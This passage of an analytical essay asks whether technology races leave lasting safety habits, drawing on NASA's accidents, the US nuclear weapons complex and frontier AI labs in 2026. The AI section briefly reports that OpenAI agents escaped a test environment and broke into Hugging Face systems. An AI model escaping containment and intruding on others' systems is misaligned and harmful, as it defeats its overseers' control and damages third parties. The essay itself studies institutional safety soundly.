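This is good evidence that an organisation can acquire a lasting habit of accepting danger. But the habit began with the Shuttle's first flights in 1981, twelve years after the Moon landing, so it need not have come from Apollo, and Vaughan does not claim that it did. It also resembles path dependence more than an imprint, because each safe landing made the earlier decision harder to reverse.

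The Columbia board's report contains the same analysis, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff and largely wrote chapter 8, which compares the two accidents. That chapter also says that bureaucratic rules had overridden Apollo's respect for the judgement of working engineers, while chapter 5 says that the culture had survived. Both statements can be true if NASA kept its confidence but lost its respect for engineers' judgement. In that case, it makes little sense to speak of a single Apollo culture that either lasted or disappeared.

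### What scarcity did

Vaughan attributes the loss of that respect to what she calls a culture of production. In her view, the White House and Congress repeatedly approved ambitious plans without paying for them. To survive, NASA had to promise a cheap vehicle that flew often, and its staff learned to value efficiency, schedules and the chain of command alongside good engineering. Shuttle managers worked under those demands every year, so most of her account describes the effects of continuing pressure.

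Before the Challenger accident, NASA was under pressure to keep the Shuttle on schedule. *Reusable Launch Vehicles or Expendable Launch Vehicles?* (2023), NASA's history of launch policy, describes how the agency marketed the Shuttle as able to put any satellite into orbit. In 1981 President Reagan made it the main launcher for military and civil government missions, and in 1982 he opened it to commercial customers. NASA stopped ordering two older kinds of rocket, and the Air Force began to close the production lines for a third. Between November 1982 and January 1986 the Shuttle carried 24 communications satellites on 11 flights. A delay therefore affected customers who had few other ways into space. By then NASA was competing for launch business rather than racing to the Moon.

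The Challenger accident eased the pressure to launch somewhat. Reagan took NASA out of the business of launching private satellites, and the Shuttle did not fly for 32 months. NASA reviewed its list of critical parts, set up a system to track faults over time and gave astronauts a say in launch decisions. The pressure returned in the 1990s. The International Space Station depended on the Shuttle, and from 1994 the government made NASA cover the station's cost overruns from the human spaceflight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large programme. NASA cut its safety staff again and relied more on contractors to check their own work. By late 2002 managers were working towards a February 2004 launch of Node 2, a section of the station, and staff were giving up evenings and weekends to meet the date.

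Caution thus rose after the pressure eased and fell after it returned, as we would expect if NASA's behaviour depended on continuing pressure. Shock at seven deaths could also explain the rise, since the pressure eased at the same time as the accident. The foam record provides a slightly better test. In June 1992 a piece about 26 by 10 inches came off the ramp and caused the largest area of tile damage in the Shuttle's history up to then. Two days before the next flight, one NASA office closed the case by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". There was already some pressure to keep going, because the Shuttle was flying six to eight times a year in the early 1990s. But the pressure was not yet at its worst, as most of the budget cuts were still to come and the station had not yet become the priority.

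Production pressure therefore left nobody the time to study foam properly, and out of habit few people thought they needed to. The best evidence for habit is the lack of complaints. Vaughan points out that booster engineers had written worried memos for years before Challenger, but the investigators found no similar series about foam. If managers had overruled alarmed engineers to protect the schedule, the files should contain some record of that alarm.

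Selection explains less in NASA's case. No rival drove NASA out of business or took its place, so the race could not have eliminated all but the hastiest space agency. Selection may have occurred among NASA's staff, because the agency cut safety posts before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents and, by 2003, a career in safety had lost prestige. But these changes resulted from budget cuts long after the Moon landing.

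### The fire of 1967

Both the board and Vaughan compare the Shuttle years with Apollo, so it matters how careful Apollo was. On 27 January 1967, three Apollo astronauts were sealed in a spacecraft on the launch pad for a test. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, along with nylon netting and Velcro that workers would have removed before a real flight. A spark, probably from faulty wiring, started a fire. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not open it against the cabin pressure, and all three died.

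The historian Alexander Brown describes the investigation of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire in *NASA Cultures*. The review board found that the Apollo team had neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety" and reported many faults in design, manufacture and quality control. Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, had visited North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, in 1965. He had warned the company in writing that he could find no substantial reason to trust its future performance.

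The Apollo 1 fire looks in some ways like an early case of normalised deviance. NASA had already flown Mercury and Gemini crews in pure oxygen without a fire, and nobody treated a ground test without fuel as dangerous. If so, the habit could form without a decade of tight budgets, because Apollo had more money than any NASA programme since. This counts against any version of Vaughan's argument in which scarcity turned a purely technical and careful organisation into a careless one, though scarcity may have made an existing weakness worse.

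The fire both supports and weakens the board's account. It shows that people at NASA overlooked known hazards during the race, which is the behaviour that supposedly lasted. But NASA's conduct changed quickly afterwards, while the race was still on. Brown regards the fire as the moment when the agency fully accepted systems engineering, a method from the missile programmes that treats managing a large project as an engineering problem in its own right. NASA was still able to learn and become more careful while working to a deadline, and two astronauts walked on the Moon thirty months after the fire.

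NASA seems to have lost its speed more than its tolerance of danger. After Challenger, it took 32 months to redesign a booster joint and fly again, longer than it took to go from the Apollo 1 fire to the Moon landing. The tasks were different, and caution is a good reason to be slow. Even so, the comparison fits the laboratory experiments, which suggest that a group may give up tiring habits and keep those that save effort.

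### The case for decay

McCurdy's *Inside NASA* (1993) used interviews and a survey of employees to argue that NASA's early norms had weakened. Those norms included testing hardware thoroughly, keeping technical skills in-house and letting engineers do hands-on work. As NASA aged, it handed more of that work to contractors, and its engineers spent more time supervising.

Decay here means that the race left traits that faded over time. The traits McCurdy describes were mostly good. An agency that lost them would become slower, more bureaucratic and possibly more dangerous, because people who no longer build and test things are worse at noticing when something is wrong. The Columbia board found signs of this in the Shuttle programme, which had cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half and moved from checking contractors' work comprehensively to sampling it. On this reading,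 the accidents happened partly because the Apollo culture had gone, which is almost the opposite of the board's own claim that it survived.

Employees' memories are weak evidence for this argument. The book appeared seven years after Challenger, when people were still contrasting Apollo's success with the Shuttle's failure. Employees who were asked about the Apollo years then are likely to have remembered them as better than they were. Surveys of the same staff in 1968 and 1988 would have been much more convincing.

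Brown makes a related complaint about histories of NASA, many of which tell a story of decline and fall from Apollo. He asks for a more realistic comparison of how safe Apollo and the Shuttle were. Columbia was the second Shuttle lost in 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8%. Apollo flew 11 crewed missions and brought every crew home. If each of those missions had been as dangerous as a Shuttle flight, there would still have been an 82% chance of all 11 crews returning. Apollo's flight record is therefore very weak evidence about whether it was more careful, and that record excludes the three men who died in the Apollo 1 fire.

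### What the accident reports leave out

Brown's main objection concerns how investigators write about engineering. The 1967 report gave wider causes a single paragraph, the Challenger commission treated them as contributing factors, and the Columbia board gave them the same weight as the technical cause. This change may only reflect investigators' growing interest in culture, rather than NASA's culture becoming more important or getting worse. The 1967 board barely looked at culture, so its silence is not evidence that Apollo's culture was healthy.

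Brown also finds that the reports explain managers' decisions by their history and surroundings but treat engineering as if it had no history. His best example is a calculation called Crater. Allen Richardson of the aerospace company Rockwell devised it in 1966 to estimate the damage when small, fast objects hit layered surfaces such as those of the Apollo spacecraft. It was based on a limited set of tests. Engineers later turned it into a spreadsheet and in the process lost track of those limits.

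In January 2003 a Boeing engineer used a tool called Crater to assess the foam strike on Columbia. The foam was 640 times larger than anything within the tool's valid range. Crater predicted that it would have gone through the heat protection and exposed the aluminium wing. The engineers knew the tool had limits but did not know how to correct for them, and they dismissed the result as too pessimistic.

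Crater is a rare example of something from the race with a direct link to the Columbia accident. Like many tools, it had outlasted nearly everyone who understood it. Its output was a warning, not a source of haste or risk-taking in the Shuttle years, but the people who received it no longer had the knowledge to take it seriously. This loss of knowledge fits decay better than the survival of a can-do culture, though neither the board nor McCurdy built their case on it.

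### A pendulum, and an office that never became independent

Stephen Johnson, a historian of systems engineering, sees repeated swings between caution and cost-cutting, a pattern distinct from both survival and decay. After an accident, everyone accepts that extra checks are worth the money. Once enough years of success have made the checks look wasteful, managers remove them until something fails.

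NASA's record fits well with the idea that its attention to safety swings like a pendulum, increasing after an accident and then fading. The agency tightened its management after 1967 and again after 1986. In the 1990s it adopted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper" and undid many of the safety changes of the 1980s. The three fatal accidents came 19 and 17 years apart, long enough for many of the people who remembered the last one to leave. Forgetting could produce this pattern without any lasting trait from the race. But two swings are little evidence, and the idea could explain almost any sequence of accidents unless someone predicts how long the next swing will take.

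At least one trait of NASA, its lack of an independent safety organisation, changed little between 1967 and 2003. At the 1967 hearings on the Apollo 1 fire, Donald Rumsfeld, then a congressman, asked why the agency had no such organisation. In 1986 the Challenger commission recommended a safety office at headquarters with direct authority over all of NASA's safety work. NASA created the office without that authority, and each centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. In 2003 the Columbia board again recommended an independent authority. By then NASA had already started to design its own safety centre, which did not meet the board's description, and Vaughan reports that staff resisted the change.

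This arrangement lasted 36 years, through a race, a long period of tight budgets and many changes of leadership. It is the best candidate for a lasting trait that goes back to Apollo, and documents from each period record it. But the race may not have produced it, because managers in any large organisation have a constant incentive to control the people who can stop their projects.

The US Navy's submarine service is a useful comparison because it also developed in competition with the Soviet Union. Within two months of losing the nuclear submarine Thresher in 1963, it started SUBSAFE, a programme in which an organisation separate from the project managers checks that each submarine meets its safety requirements. By 2003 the Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. From 1996 it taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the Challenger accident,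 while the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had used none of its own accidents to train new engineers.

Technology races evidently do not produce the same safety habits everywhere. The board noted that the Navy's SUBSAFE programme was relatively immune to budget pressure. Comparing it with NASA therefore gives some support to Vaughan's emphasis on money, but cannot separate the effect of steady funding from that of an independent safety organisation, because the Navy had both.

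### Trying to measure the culture

After the Columbia report, NASA decided to measure and change its culture. On 16 December 2003 it invited companies to bid for the work, with proposals due on 6 January, then extended the deadline by ten days. The project was to last three years, but NASA wanted data on cultural change within six months, in time for the next planned Shuttle flight. Vaughan remarks that this effort to change a culture driven by deadlines was itself rushed to meet a deadline.

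The contractor began by surveying employees in 2004, and the initial response rate was 40%. Suppose 70% of those who replied had said they felt free to raise safety concerns. The share among all employees would be 88% if everyone who did not reply also felt free to do so, and 28% if none of them did. People who are afraid to speak up may also be less willing to fill in a form about it, so the survey could easily overstate how many employees felt free to raise concerns.

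Vaughan's deeper objection was that people inside a culture cannot see all of it. A manager who has accepted foam damage for ten years will sincerely say that he takes safety seriously. She recommended that outside researchers watch people work at NASA and read the records, and that they be replaced each year so that they did not come to share the staff's assumptions. A survey also cannot show which parts of the culture came from Apollo, because no comparable survey exists from the 1960s.

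Fault records would be a better measure. For each year since the first crewed flights, a researcher could count how many departures from design requirements NASA found, how many it fixed at the cause and how many it accepted, then compare these figures with the flight schedule and budget. NASA is now competing with China to put people on the Moon again, so an accident in the coming years would be hard to interpret, because either an old habit or a new deadline could have caused it. The quieter years are more informative. If NASA accepted as many known faults when it had time and money to spare as when it was short of both, that would be evidence of a habit, and the figures for the 1960s would show whether NASA already had it during the race.

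## The US nuclear weapons complex after the Cold War

The American nuclear weapons complex, the laboratories and factories that design and build the country's nuclear weapons, had a clearer break between racing and not racing than NASA did. The arms race with the Soviet Union waned in the late 1980s, and weapons production ended in 1992. Many of the same sites continued to handle dangerous materials for decades, watched by independent inspectors. If the race had left people there with a habit of putting output before safety, it should have shown even when there was little output to deliver.

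The break is less clean than those dates suggest, because safety problems had already shut the main production plants by early 1989 and outside inspectors took up their posts that year. Within about four years, the complex lost its rival, most of its production work and its freedom from outside inspection. If accidents fell afterwards, a simple before-and-after comparison could not show which change was responsible. If accidents did not fall, that would be more informative, because all three changes should have reduced them.

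### A diagnosis made before the race ended

In February 1989 James Watkins, a retired admiral and President Bush's choice for energy secretary, told a Senate committee that the weapons programme had a "deeply embedded 35-year culture" that urgently needed to change. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Watkins Pledges Nuclear Safety in Energy Dept*, he complained that officials had been too preoccupied with secrecy and production goals. They had paid almost no attention to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station, which had changed how civilian operators ran their reactors.

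Watkins's description of the Energy Department's culture cannot show that the arms race left a lasting one, although people often cite it as evidence. The Cold War was not over when he spoke, and staff who put production first were doing what the government had asked of them. He also had little reason to defend his predecessors' record. Not everyone in the department shared the culture he described, as cautious safety officials were already in conflict with production managers who wanted to restart the plants.

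Rezendes (1990), in *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex*, told Congress on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), its audit agency, that the complex was "virtually shut-down". It had 17 major facilities and about 80,000 workers. Private contractors ran the sites for the Energy Department, which had paid some of them large performance awards despite serious safety problems, so contractors had a financial reason to put production first. The department was changing the awards so that environment, safety and health would count for at least 51% of each evaluation.

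Rezendes still expected attitudes to change slowly, because experienced staff were used to production coming first. In effect, he was predicting that this disposition would last. He did not say for how long, but he made the prediction before anyone knew the outcome.

### Inspectors who could only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, with seats for five technical experts. The Board can investigate accidents, issue subpoenas and hold public hearings. It can also send formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond but can reject them. Congress chose not to create a full regulator because many policymakers feared that one would delay essential weapons work.

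*Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a history the Library of Congress wrote for the Board, attributes the Board's creation partly to the end of the arms race. The urgency of the race had justified secrecy and the priority given to production. As the race waned, and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the public became less willing to accept that trade-off. Any later improvement in safety could therefore be due to the Board's inspectors, even if attitudes inside the complex stayed the same.

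In the Board's first 20 years, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation it made. But accepting a recommendation only commits the department to a plan, and the Board may have avoided recommendations it expected a secretary to refuse.

By 1997 there were complaints that safety reviews had become excessive. The Department of Energy (1997) sent Congress a study of the weapons programme by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation. The study described a system in which "everybody reviews everything until everyone is satisfied". A contractor could receive a hundred pages of comments from almost anyone in the department, and the reviewers did not agree on what counted as safe. Plants and equipment stood idle pending approval.

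This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a production-first culture still dominated the complex five years after production ended. The study relied mainly on interviews with officials and contractors, who had reasons to dislike reviews, so it may overstate the delays. Slow office approvals also don't guarantee careful laboratory work.

### Ten years of integrated safety management

In 1995 the Board recommended that the department combine its many separate safety programmes. The result was integrated safety management, under which staff plan safety as part of each job. They define the work, analyse its hazards, set controls, work within them and use what they learn to improve the next job. The department declared the first stage complete at all its sites in 2000.

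In *Integrated Safety Management*, Matthews (2006) reviewed the results at seven weapons sites. He was a member of the Board, so he was partly judging his own organisation's idea. He spent two days at each site, typically interviewing five managers and watching three operations. He found that planning had become more formal everywhere, but concluded that it was "not clear" whether the sites were safer. Some workers told him they did their jobs exactly as they had five years earlier, but with more paperwork.

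The accident figures were no clearer. The rate of injuries that led to lost workdays had fallen by more than 50% in 12 years, but only to slightly below its level before 1990, which had been almost 50% lower than in the early 1990s. Matthews allowed that the rise around 1990 might only reflect a change in how the complex counted injuries. The number of investigations into serious accidents had not fallen at all, even though weapons production had ended.

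That last figure lends some support to Rezendes's prediction, but the differences between sites complicate it. Matthews ranked the sites by how well they applied the new system, and the production plants ranked well above the laboratories.

| Site | Type | Serious accident investigations since about 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Laboratory | 12 |
| Lawrence Livermore | Laboratory | 4 |
| Sandia | Laboratory | 1 |
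| Nevada Test Site | Test site | 4 |
| Y-12 | Production plant | 5 |
| Pantex | Production plant | 1 |
| Savannah River tritium operations | Production plant | 1 |

Matthews judged the tritium operations at Savannah River probably the best in the complex, although they shared a site with reactors that safety problems had shut down by early 1989. He credited the standards of the companies that had run the site, the money and urgency put into restarting one of the reactors, and managers who spent time on the factory floor. If he was right, a site at the centre of the arms race acquired good safety habits within two decades, even though any lesson from the race about putting production first should have been strongest in the factories.

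Selection may explain part of the plants' lead, because the comparison left out Rocky Flats in Colorado, one of the plants that had shut. Rocky Flats made plutonium parts. The gap is also smaller in the accident counts than in the ranking. The two laboratories other than Los Alamos averaged 2.5 investigations each, and the plants averaged 2.3. Los Alamos did the widest range of work, so the variety of hazards there may explain some of its accidents.

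Matthews found a distinctive attitude in the laboratories, where many scientists trusted their own expertise and saw written controls as a burden. Slotin's colleagues at Los Alamos trusted his judgement in a similar way in 1946, and the attitude may well have survived from the wartime laboratory. But Matthews traced it to the value scientists place on intellectual freedom, which they could have learned without a technology race.

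The Nevada Test Site did as well as the plants, which Matthews thought might be due to the strict safety culture of underground nuclear testing. Testing stopped in 1992, so the site's carefulness could be a habit it formed during the arms race and kept afterwards. But the site also had little hazardous work in 2006 and did it deliberately slowly, which would make any site look more careful.

### What the accident counts can show

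Matthews warned that changing the culture could take decades. If a tenth of the staff were replaced each year, and newcomers picked up the old habit half as strongly as the staff they joined, 28% of it would have remained by 2017, 25 years after production ended. Accidents caused by the habit should then have become steadily rarer.

The Center for Public Integrity's *Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture* (2017) reported the opposite. Its journalists counted the violation notices, letters and consent orders that the Energy Department sent to weapons contractors after accidents, and found 5 in 2013, 16 in 2015 and 12 in 2016. A fading habit cannot by itself explain a rise, so either something else had changed or the count is misleading.

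Such a count depends on three things:

notices = hazardous jobs × accidents per job × share of accidents that lead to a notice

If the number of hazardous jobs rose by 60% and officials became twice as likely to send a notice, the number of notices would rise from 5 to 16 even if everyone worked as carefully as before. We cannot rule this out because the figures do not include the number of hazardous jobs.

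Notices also come years after the accidents. An explosion at Sandia in August 2011 led to a notice in September 2014, and accidents there in 2012 and 2013 led to another in November 2015. The complex is run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. Its top safety official, James McConnell, did not dispute the rise, and suggested that accidents might have increased a year or two before notices did.

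The numbers are small, too. If the notices were independent and the underlying rate had not changed, a gap as wide as 5 to 16 would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and one as wide as 5 to 12 about 14% of the time. The comparison also begins with 2013, which may have been an unusually quiet year.

McConnell offered a different measure, the number of working days lost to accidents, which had stayed fairly steady for six years and was lower than in similar industries. But the NNSA's chart used the 2015 industry figure for every year, so it did not show that industry had been improving while the weapons sites had not. None of these figures goes back to the arms race, so they cannot show whether the complex was more or less careful in 2015 than in 1985.

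### Pay, oversight, old buildings and waste

The 2011 explosion at Sandia is an example of continuing pressure. Workers were melting lithium for an experiment on reactor technology when the heater cracked, and the blast lifted the building's roof. They had three days left to finish the project, which government investigators found was far enough behind schedule to "encourage short cuts". That deadline explains the haste without reference to the Cold War.

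Contractors also lost little money when things went wrong. Over ten years, the department waived or significantly reduced 19 of the 21 major fines it could have imposed, and contractors earned an average of 86% of the maximum profit available. In 1990 the department had promised that environment, safety and health together would make up at least 51% of the criteria for contractors' profits, but by 2017 workplace safety was only a small part of them. If the earlier reform had lapsed, the old incentive had partly returned, and that would be enough to explain why the old behaviour returned without assuming a lasting habit.

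A Sandia official denied in an internal paper that contractors worked harder when their fees were at risk. If that is true, weak penalties cannot explain much. But Sandia's managers were then working out how to negotiate higher guaranteed profits in place of performance pay, so it suited them to believe that performance pay did not work.

Federal oversight of the weapons sites was thin. By 2012 the Department of Energy had scrapped 38 of its 80 safety directives for the sites after the laboratories complained that they were onerous. In 2015 Congress limited the NNSA to 1,690 staff, who oversaw 42,404 contractor employees, or about 25 each. Weak oversight leaves people free to act on their existing incentives or habits, though it does not itself make them careless.

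The race left behind old buildings, which are a lasting legacy but not an organisational trait. Rezendes blamed the state of the plants on age and a failure to invest. Repairing the damage and cleaning up the sites could cost up to $155 billion, about 18 times the complex's annual budget request. This looks like a capability trap on a national scale, in which managers put off maintenance to keep production going and their successors had to work in worse buildings. Even very careful staff would have had more accidents in these buildings than in well-maintained ones.

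The end of production also gave the sites a new job, clearing up waste. In 2014 waste that Los Alamos had packed improperly exploded in an underground store in New Mexico and exposed 21 people to radiation. The accident had cost the government an estimated $1.5 billion by 2017. The clean-up has also been slow. In The Spokesman-Review's *New Mexico rebukes federal agency over nuclear waste at Los Alamos*, state regulators accuse the department of a "long-standing lack of urgency" after years of missed deadlines. If the arms race left a lasting trait, it was probably a belief that making weapons matters more than other work, rather than a general tendency to hurry.

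Don Nichols, who was in charge of safety at the NNSA from 2013 to 2016, said laboratory managers did not mean to neglect safety, but felt that a nuclear weapon would keep people safe and so had to be finished. They could have learned this belief from colleagues who had worked through the Cold War. But they were still responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, so the belief also suited their job.

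A 2011 incident at Los Alamos is harder to blame on present pressure. People there mishandled rods of plutonium for a photo shoot and came close to a nuclear accident (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026, *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*). As with Slotin's demonstration, no weapon depended on the photo shoot. The incident suggests that some people at the laboratory had become too comfortable with plutonium, though that could have happened without a race. The laboratory then shut its plutonium facility for several years, which does not fit a culture that puts production first.

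### Making plutonium pits again

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. Rocky Flats made pits for much of the Cold War and closed in 1989 after an FBI raid. Los Alamos made a small number between 2007 and 2011, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Federal memo urges increased plutonium pit production at LANL* (2026). In October 2024, Los Alamos completed the first pit of a new type that met the standard for use in a weapon, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*.

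Since 2018 the NNSA had planned for Los Alamos to make 30 plutonium pits a year. On 11 February 2026 David Beck, who runs its weapons programmes, told the sites in a memo that Los Alamos should reach 60 a year by the end of 2028 and be able to make 100. Liang (2026) adds in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* that a second plant, at Savannah River, is not due to be finished until September 2035. By July 2026 the plutonium facility at Los Alamos was running round the clock, according to KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026).

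Beck justified the speed by pointing to adversaries who were improving their nuclear forces and to a new era of "great power competition". The need for new pits so soon is disputed. A 2025 study by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, found that plutonium was ageing slowly and posed no imminent risk to existing weapons, though it still recommended restoring the ability to make pits. Spaulding and Asplund conclude that the current pace is unnecessary and dangerous. Even if Spaulding and Asplund are right, the NNSA's leaders believe they are in a race, which puts new competitive pressure on the agency.

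The evidence suggests that an old production culture had not simply survived until it was needed again. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group that opposes the programme and published Beck's memo, quotes him as writing that acceleration "will demand fundamental changes to our institutional culture". He would hardly have needed to ask for such changes if the culture of the 1980s were still in place. Los Alamos was also mainly a research laboratory during the Cold War, so it had no habits of mass production to revive.

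The complex had even lost some of its technical knowledge. In the early 2000s one warhead programme ran $69 million over budget and fell behind because the NNSA had forgotten how to make a material it needed, according to the Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* (2025). Bad habits may be easier to keep than knowledge of a difficult manufacturing process, but both depend on experienced people, and someone who was 25 when production ended in 1992 would be 59 in 2026. A few veterans remain in senior posts. Beck has worked in the complex for more than 40 years, so he started during the arms race. He may have kept its priorities, but he was also carrying out the policy of the government that appointed him.

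The government relaxed its rules as the pressure grew. Wilden (2026), in *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key*, reports that the government is rewriting dozens of safety, construction and oversight rules to speed up warhead work, under an initiative called Project Velocity. The head of the NNSA said the agency was now "focused on weapons production". If a production-first culture takes hold under these conditions, the agency's leaders will have created it deliberately.

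Outside checks weakened at the same time. The Safety Board lost its quorum in January 2025 and was down to one member that October (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless the government appointed new members. The NNSA also fired more than 300 of its staff in February 2025, then reinstated most of them. Production had increased and inspection had decreased, the reverse of what happened from 1988 to 1992, so it will again be hard to tell which of the two caused any change in safety.

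In June 2026 a fire broke out at the Los Alamos plutonium facility in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, reports that the federal safety board considered it the fourth preventable glovebox fire since 2023. The first came well before Beck's memo, but the laboratory was already preparing to make pits, so the timing fits growing pressure at least as well as an old habit.

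Most gloveboxes at the facility also lack the required automatic fire-suppression systems. The building is almost 50 years old, so this gap may well be older than the new targets. If the files show that managers knew about it in the 1990s, had the money to fix it and left it alone even when they had no pits to deliver, that would be good evidence of a lasting tolerance of danger. If they asked for the money and did not get it, the gap would instead result from tight budgets.

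## AI labs: what the race has changed and how a slowdown would test it

The nuclear weapons complex had little to produce for decades before the pressure returned. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, have had no such break, so any claim about how they will behave after the race is still a forecast. A slowdown of the kind several labs asked for in 2026 would be the first chance to test such forecasts.

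### What has changed so far

The clearest change is in the safety commitments of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version as committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported in March that the company now promised to delay dangerous work only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

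The new wording makes Anthropic's caution depend on its position in the race, which is what we would expect from continuing pressure. The change looks like a deliberate choice rather than a habit that crept in unnoticed. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for it, openly called the earlier approach a mistake, and he had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The change could still have a lasting effect if nobody restores the old rule once rivals slow down. Restoring it would not be difficult, given that the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

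Later in the year, labs became more careful in some ways. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in September. That month, Anthropic agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks.

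The labs did all this while still competing with the same rivals, and NASA also became more careful in the middle of a race, after the Apollo 1 fire. This is some evidence that racing doesn't make organisations steadily more reckless, but most of the evidence about the labs comes from their own announcements.

Release speed is harder to interpret. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan commentary, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google in about five weeks, between mid-October and 18 November. That is fast, but Google may have completed every check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes much of the recent acceleration to AI systems that help build their successors. If he is right, release intervals would shrink even at a lab that had become more cautious.

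Governments also affected release dates. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). How long labs spend evaluating models would be more informative than release dates, but companies rarely open records of this unless something has gone wrong, so outsiders know much more about what labs promise than about how long they test.

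### Are the labs normalising deviance?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier labs are prone to the process Vaughan described at NASA. They identify four mechanisms in past disasters and look for each in AI.

| Mechanism | Example from a past disaster | Counterpart in AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule before the Challenger accident | Competition makes a safety test look like a delay |
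| False assurance from past success | Shuttle flights that survived damage to the O-rings | Each harmless release sets the baseline for a stronger model |
| Structural secrecy | Informal workarounds at Three Mile Island that operators did not report | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing staff did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX that the regulator nominally oversaw | Labs write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

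The fourth comparison is the most persuasive because anyone can check it against published policies. Barkett and colleagues conclude that a lab could complete every step of its safety process and still become steadily less safe. They also think AI labs are in a worse position than NASA was, because NASA at least had mature procedures to drift away from. This complicates their own argument, because deviance is a departure from some standard, and if the industry's current practice is the only standard, it is hard to say how far a lab has departed from it.

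All three cases that Barkett and colleagues studied ended in disaster. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, and acknowledge that they show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. Suppose that 95% of organisations that later have a disaster show all four mechanisms, but so do 80% of those that never have one. Finding all four in a lab would then raise a 10% estimate of disaster only to about 12%. A study that included careful organisations under similar pressure, such as the US Navy's submarine service, would provide a better estimate.

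There is also little evidence from inside the labs. Barkett and colleagues suggest using public accounts by people who left OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. These could show when standards changed, but people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. Resignations may also change a lab, which becomes hastier if enough of its more cautious staff leave. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making models behave as intended), publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said and stayed.

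Barkett and colleagues accept that both the resignations and the policy revisions could reflect labs learning under difficult conditions. To tell the difference, they propose checking whether policies change in response to new safety information, which would suggest learning, or loosen in response to competitive events, which would suggest that labs are normalising deviance.

The events of 2026 give a mixed result. Anthropic cited competition when it loosened its policy in February, but OpenAI's pause followed a safety failure, and Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. These events are too few to settle the question. Loosening a policy also does not by itself show a lasting habit, because a lab that simply responded to its rivals would do the same whenever they gained on it. We can distinguish that lab from one that has normalised deviance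 only when the rivals ease off, because it would then have a reason to restore its old rules, while a lab that has normalised deviance would see nothing wrong with the new ones.

### Two models of present incentives

Economists have shown that labs could race dangerously without having acquired any habit of racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

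When more than a certain number of firms compete, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI brings the winner 50 units if all goes well, but has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so everyone would be better off if nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect to lose 40, while a firm that joins with an even chance of winning can expect to lose 25. Even if joining raised the chance of catastrophe to 50%, the firm's expected loss would be 37.5, which is still less than 40, so it would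 still race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI labs. Its model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going more slowly leaves more time for safety research, which lowers the risk at every later stage.

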